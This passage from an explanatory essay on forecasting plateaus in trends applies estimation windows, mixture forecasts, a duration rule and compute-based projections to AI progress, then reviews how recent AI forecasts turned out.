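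The same reasoning extends to eight quarters ahead. The table gives the typical error, averaged over many series with this pattern.

| Window for estimating the drift | Growth never slowed | Lasting stop | Pause that ends now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 quarters | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.4 |
| All 16 quarters | 3.5 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6.3 |

The last column matters because the theory of window choice assumes no further break during the forecast period, and the end of a pause is such a break. A short window works well for a lasting slowdown but badly for a pause. Averaging the two forecasts does at least as well as the short window in every column.

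Pesaran and Pick recommend averaging forecasts from many estimation windows, which does not require knowing when the break occurred. In their simulations, averaging was more accurate than estimating the break date with the Bai-Perron method and using only the data after it, except when the change in drift was as large as the noise. On weekly returns from twenty stock-index futures, averaging had the lowest error overall, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

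### A mixture of readings

A mixture forecast directly uses the probabilities from the earlier update for each explanation of the flat year. Suppose a pause would last one more year before growth returned to 1 a quarter.

| Explanation | Probability | Index in eight quarters | Underlying ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 55% | 20 | 20 |
| Pause | 15% | 16 | 16 |
| Lasting slowdown | 15% | 12 | 12 |
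| Measurement artifact | 15% | 12 | 24 |
| Weighted average | | 17 | 18.8 |

The mixture's average of 17 is close to the random walk's 18. But with the same noise around each explanation, the mixture gives a 27 percent chance that the index will be at 14 or below, compared with 12 percent for the random walk. A planner who needs to prepare for a stall would care more about this difference than about the average.

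| Method | Index in eight quarters |
|---|---|
| Regression line through the first three years | 23.7 |
| Random walk, drift from the first three years | 20 |
| Random walk, drift from all sixteen quarters | 18 |
| Mixture | 17 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 15.8 |
| Average of long and short windows | 15 |
| Random walk, drift from the last four quarters | 12 |

Although these forecasts use the same data, they cover almost the whole range from no growth to a full recovery. The mixture is useful because its assumptions are easy to see and change. If another test showed that ability was still rising, the forecaster could raise the probability that the plateau is an artifact without changing the rest of the method. But the weights are still judgements, and the wrong ones can produce a precise but poor forecast.

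### The duration rule

A forecaster with no idea what drives a trend can use its age. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applies a rule often called Lindy's Law, under which something that has lasted a years should last about a years more. It follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. The share of its life already over is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. For a trend of age a to end within t years, that share must be at least a/(a + t), so

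probability of ending within t years = t / (a + t)

Counting AI's current era of rapid growth from 2019 makes it seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22 percent. It has an even chance of lasting another seven. (Seven years is the median and not the mean, which is infinite under this formula.)

The rule works for plateaus too. A plateau that has lasted one year has an even chance of ending within another year, as the mixture's pause did, and a two-thirds chance of ending within two. A plateau that has lasted 27 years has just under a 4 percent chance of ending in the next year, about the same rate as in the old engineering records. Those records include no plateau shorter than five years, so they can't confirm the higher chances for young plateaus.

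The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began with reasoning models in late 2024, it was about two years old in late 2026, and its chance of ending within two years is 50 percent rather than 22 percent. Alexander himself calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary and says he does not know what the assumed distribution means for AI.

The assumption that the trend is being observed at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask whether a trend is ending when something already looks wrong. The rule leaves out everything else a forecaster knows. In 2004 it would have given the 25-year rise in clock speeds a 4 percent chance of ending within a year, even though engineers could already measure the leakage that was about to end it. Alexander recommends the rule only as a default for people who have no model of the process, and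 asks those who have one to explain why they expect something different.

### Forecasts built from inputs

Every method described so far can detect a plateau only after the measure flattens. A forecast built from inputs can predict a slowdown while the measure is still rising, if the forecaster identifies an input that can't keep growing.

Spending on AI chips is such an input. It grew about 2.7-fold a year to reach $60 billion a quarter at the end of 2025. After five more years at that rate, it would reach about $34 trillion a year, more than a quarter of the world economy. The growth rate must therefore fall well before the end of 2030, and many forecasters expect growth in computing power to slow around that date. This calculation gives a latest plausible date for the slowdown, which investors could bring forward by several years.

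Forecasting capability from this requires a link between inputs and outputs. Whitfill and colleagues found that training compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year. If spending stopped rising, better chips alone would increase compute by about 1.5-fold a year, down from 3.5-fold. If the two growth rates stayed proportional on a logarithmic scale, a seven-month doubling time for time horizons would then lengthen to about 22 months. Time horizons would keep growing, but the slowdown would last, and a break test might need several years of data to confirm it.

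The link between compute and time horizons is the weak part of the forecast. Time horizons began to grow about twice as fast in 2024 without a matching acceleration in compute, because companies had found a better use for the compute they had. Another such discovery could keep time horizons growing at the same pace for a while even if compute growth slowed. Time horizon growth could also slow while compute growth holds steady, because compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than total compute.

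Because spending is limited, some insiders at AI companies expect one of two outcomes. Either AI becomes able to do most research work during the rapid build-up, or progress slows afterwards and reaching that point takes many more years. A single smooth curve represents this forecast badly, because its middle path may be less likely than either outcome. A mixture of two forecasts, one for each outcome, represents it better.

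In March 2025, Todd argued from inputs that pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computing at the time of use, and software that lets models act as agents would all keep producing progress through 2028. All four were still doing so in October 2026. His figures for the end of 2026 were nevertheless too low, so getting the inputs right was not enough to predict how fast capabilities would rise.

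### How recent AI forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thought a reader who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

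| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

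Todd had expected faster progress than most, yet two of his five formal forecasts predicted progress that was much too slow. The other three fell within his stated ranges. He had given the mathematical breakthrough only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. But he and most others correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment, and his forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

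Much of his error came from expecting a partial slowdown. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or give way to the old one, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Cotra compromised similarly in January 2026 when she forecast a 24-hour time horizon, but by March she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

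Other scorings partly support the idea that forecasters are usually too cautious about AI. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress. In 2022 the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards expecting faster progress than occurred.

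Todd's comparison covers many questions but only one period of acceleration. Mathematics scores, time horizons and revenue all rose faster than expected partly for the same reasons, so they should not count as independent evidence that slowdowns are unlikely. Similar forecasts made just before a real slowdown would probably overestimate progress.

Expecting some return to the old trend was also reasonable in early 2025, when there was little data to support the new one. It became less reasonable with each quarter of fast progress, just as a flat stretch becomes stronger evidence of a plateau as it lengthens. Suppose the old trend adds 1 point a quarter, the new one adds 2, and the quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. If both trends are equally likely, the halfway forecast of 1.5 is right on average. After four quarters of 2-point gains, the probability of the new trend is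 88 percent, and the forecast should be about 1.9. Todd says he had corrected his forecasts by the end of 2025 and that they were more accurate from then on.
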